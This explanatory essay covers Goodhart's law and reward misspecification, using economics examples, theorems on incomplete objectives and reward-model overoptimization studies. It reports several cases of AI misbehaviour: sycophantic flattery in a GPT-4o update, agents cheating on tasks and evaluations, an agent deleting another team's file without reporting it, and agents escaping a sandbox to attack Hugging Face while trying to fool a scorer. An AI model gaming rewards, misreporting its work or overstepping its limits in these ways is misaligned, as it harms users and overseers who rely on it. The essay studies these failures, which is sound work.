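The usual example is inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expected, and falls by half a percentage point for each point of inflation above that. It falls because firms hire more people when prices rise faster than the wages they have already agreed to pay. For years everyone expects 2% inflation. Whenever inflation reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%, so higher inflation goes with lower unemployment in the records. The government then decides to keep inflation at 4%. Workers and firms come to expect this and set wages accordingly, so unemployment goes back to 5% and inflation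 stays at 4%.

Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and how they form expectations, because these should change less when policy changes. He assumed in his own models that expectations are rational, so his remedy also relied on an idealization.

A related rule, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

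In the inflation example, workers understand what the government is doing, but a language model can learn to exploit an error in its reward function without knowing the error exists.

### Leaving something out of the objective

Suppose an AI assistant has ten hours to divide between writing code ($x$ hours) and checking it ($y$ hours), so $x + y = 10$. Its owner's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, so she values both, and each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the one before. The assistant's objective counts only $x$.

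| Hours writing ($x$, the objective) | Hours checking ($y$) | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

The objective and the owner's utility both rise for the first five hours. After that, the objective keeps rising but her utility falls. The largest drop comes at the end, when an 11% improvement in the objective lowers her utility by 4.5 units.

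Leaving a feature out of an objective gives it a value of zero, whereas leaving it out of a description is only an abstraction. The designer may have had a good reason to leave out checking, because when the plan included nine hours of it, one more hour would have added only 0.1 to the owner's utility. The designer was making what Musgrave calls a negligibility assumption. The assumption was true at the time, but optimization then made it false by using up the checking time.

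Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. A state of the world $s$ has several attributes that a person cares about, and her utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The objective rises with every attribute it includes, but it ignores at least one.
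- The system goes on until the objective is as high as it can get.
- For every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \leq 0$ and $U(s) \geq u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or something bad.

Under these conditions, the person's utility can become arbitrarily low if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every optimization algorithm and every choice of which attributes to include.

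If the owner's utility were $x + y$, moving an hour from checking to writing would not change her utility. The compactness condition would fail, and the incomplete objective would do no harm. Subject to some technical requirements, the condition holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, as most things people want do. The harm also depends on how far utility can fall. If company rules required at least one hour of checking, the owner's utility could not drop below 2.2.

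Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimizing an objective that contains any two of these alone eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

The theorem doesn't show how soon that happens. It also assumes that everything the person values competes for the same resources, which is true of writing and checking but not of everything an assistant's owner cares about. So it supports the claim that incomplete objectives can be ruinous more strongly than the claim that a particular one will be.

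One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the objective leaves out. Suppose the assistant starts with one hour of writing, five of checking and four to spare. If it can't change the checking hours, it can only add the spare hours to writing, which raises the owner's utility from 1.6 to 3.2. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that designers who can't list everything people care about will also find it hard to make a system leave all of it alone.

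The designers can also keep revising the objective so that it always includes what the person currently cares about most. An owner who starts with one hour of writing and nine of checking should reward writing, but only until the two are equal. This gives steady improvement as long as the system wastes nothing and people revise the objective often enough to keep up with it. If the assistant reaches 9.99 hours of writing before she looks at the schedule, the revision comes too late. She must also remain able to revise the objective, which is the off-switch problem again.

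### How true reward rises and falls

Researchers had often seen language models get worse after too much optimization, but human ratings were too expensive for careful measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimized language models against those smaller models, and tracked the gold score.

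They measured optimization by how far a model's answers had moved from its original ones, using a quantity called KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. With $d$ as its square root, the gain in gold score was

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The right one is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ represents the early gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later, and their values depend on the method and the reward model.

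Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. Picking the best of 16 answers gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000, although the reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to 60,000.

Reward models trained on more comparisons did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but it did not exploit the reward model's errors any more.

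The simulated rater in these experiments always preferred the answer with the higher gold score, and its standards never changed. The assumptions of a fixed reward function and a rational rater were therefore both true, but optimization still went wrong because the reward models were small and had learned from limited data. Real people also have biases, such as a liking for long answers, that more comparisons don't remove.

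Even the part of the problem that data can fix improves slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from $M$ comparisons when the KL divergence is at most $K$:

$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the answers vary in quality, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of a large random sample is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit set by the data by 11%. Allowing more drift than the data can support gains nothing and risks making the model worse.

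The derivation assumes that each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve, which is false. But the predicted pattern still fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, accounting for 97% to 99% of the variation.

### Does it help to stay close to the original model?

RLHF usually penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the model away from the reward function's worst errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it helped no more than stopping training early would have, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

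How well such a limit works depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent of an answer's true quality, picking high-scoring answers improves true quality on average, and more optimization never makes it worse. When quality and error vary equally, about half of the apparent gain is real. The gold scores fell in those experiments, so the errors can't have been both bell-shaped and independent of quality.

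Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied *heavy-tailed* errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. The reward function then overrates about one in a million of the original model's answers by more than 1,000. A new model that behaves like the original but gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 attempts, the average score still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015.

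When extreme errors in the score are common enough, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence, and be no more useful than the original. This doesn't work if the errors follow a bell curve, because extreme errors are then so rare that making them even slightly common requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty on KL divergence can raise true quality without limit if the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed (roughly, extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve or rarer).

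Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and both seemed to be light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model overrated. If 1% of answers had used the best string they found, the average score would have risen by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and future reward functions could have heavier tails. Capping the reward would prevent this particular failure.

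### A chatbot that agreed too much

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

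A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a model can also earn good ratings by flattering users. The false assumption is that what a user approves of now is what she wants overall. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

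OpenAI's testing was also poor. None of its pre-launch tests checked for sycophancy. A trial with a few users went well, but it largely measured whether they liked the model, so it shared the new reward signal's error and could hardly detect it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The assumption about approval helps explain why training favoured flattery, while the missing test explains why the result reached the public. A good test would probably have stopped the release even with the same reward signal. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed, so nobody outside the company can tell precisely.

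### Agents that cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but not wide enough to explain the full range of results. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

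In one run, an agent was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The request mentioned space but not the other team's work, so this looks like an omitted attribute. The failure doesn't depend on a mistake about human psychology, because the file would have been lost even if the user had been perfectly rational with fixed goals.

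Cheating is also a problem for researchers measuring what models can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Rates vary a lot with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one test.

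CyberScoop reports that the institute's researchers found no relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and that they blame the techniques developers use in training. This suggests that cheating doesn't follow simply from being good at optimizing. Gray Swan's results fit this, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and cheated least. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal, for instance by designing training tasks without easy loopholes, as NIST, the US standards agency, recommends. But neither set of results includes what each company rewarded, so we can't tell from them which errors in which objectives produced the cheating.

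### When the error stays small

*Weak optimization* limits the damage because the early gains are mostly real. In the best-of-$n$ example, choosing from 16 answers gives about four fifths of the largest possible improvement, and a developer who stops there stops well before the decline begins. Using a reward function only to compare two finished models selects for its errors even less.

*Frequent correction* works if people notice the problem and act before the system has gone far. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within a few days, which was quick for a chatbot, but many people had already used it. An agent can delete a shared file in seconds, so people need to correct it before it acts, for example by approving every deletion.

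*Bounded stakes* limit how large the loss can be, like the rule that requires an hour of checking. Many failures today do little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 79% of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. These percentages are only a rough guide, because nobody has verified the reports and people don't report every incident.

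Bad behavior learned on low-stakes tasks can carry over to high-stakes ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes experiments in which models that learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm also cheated much more on serious ones.

The limits also have to hold while the system is optimizing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox with no internet access. The test's designers had relied on the sandbox to keep the stakes low. As Faisal recounts, the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.
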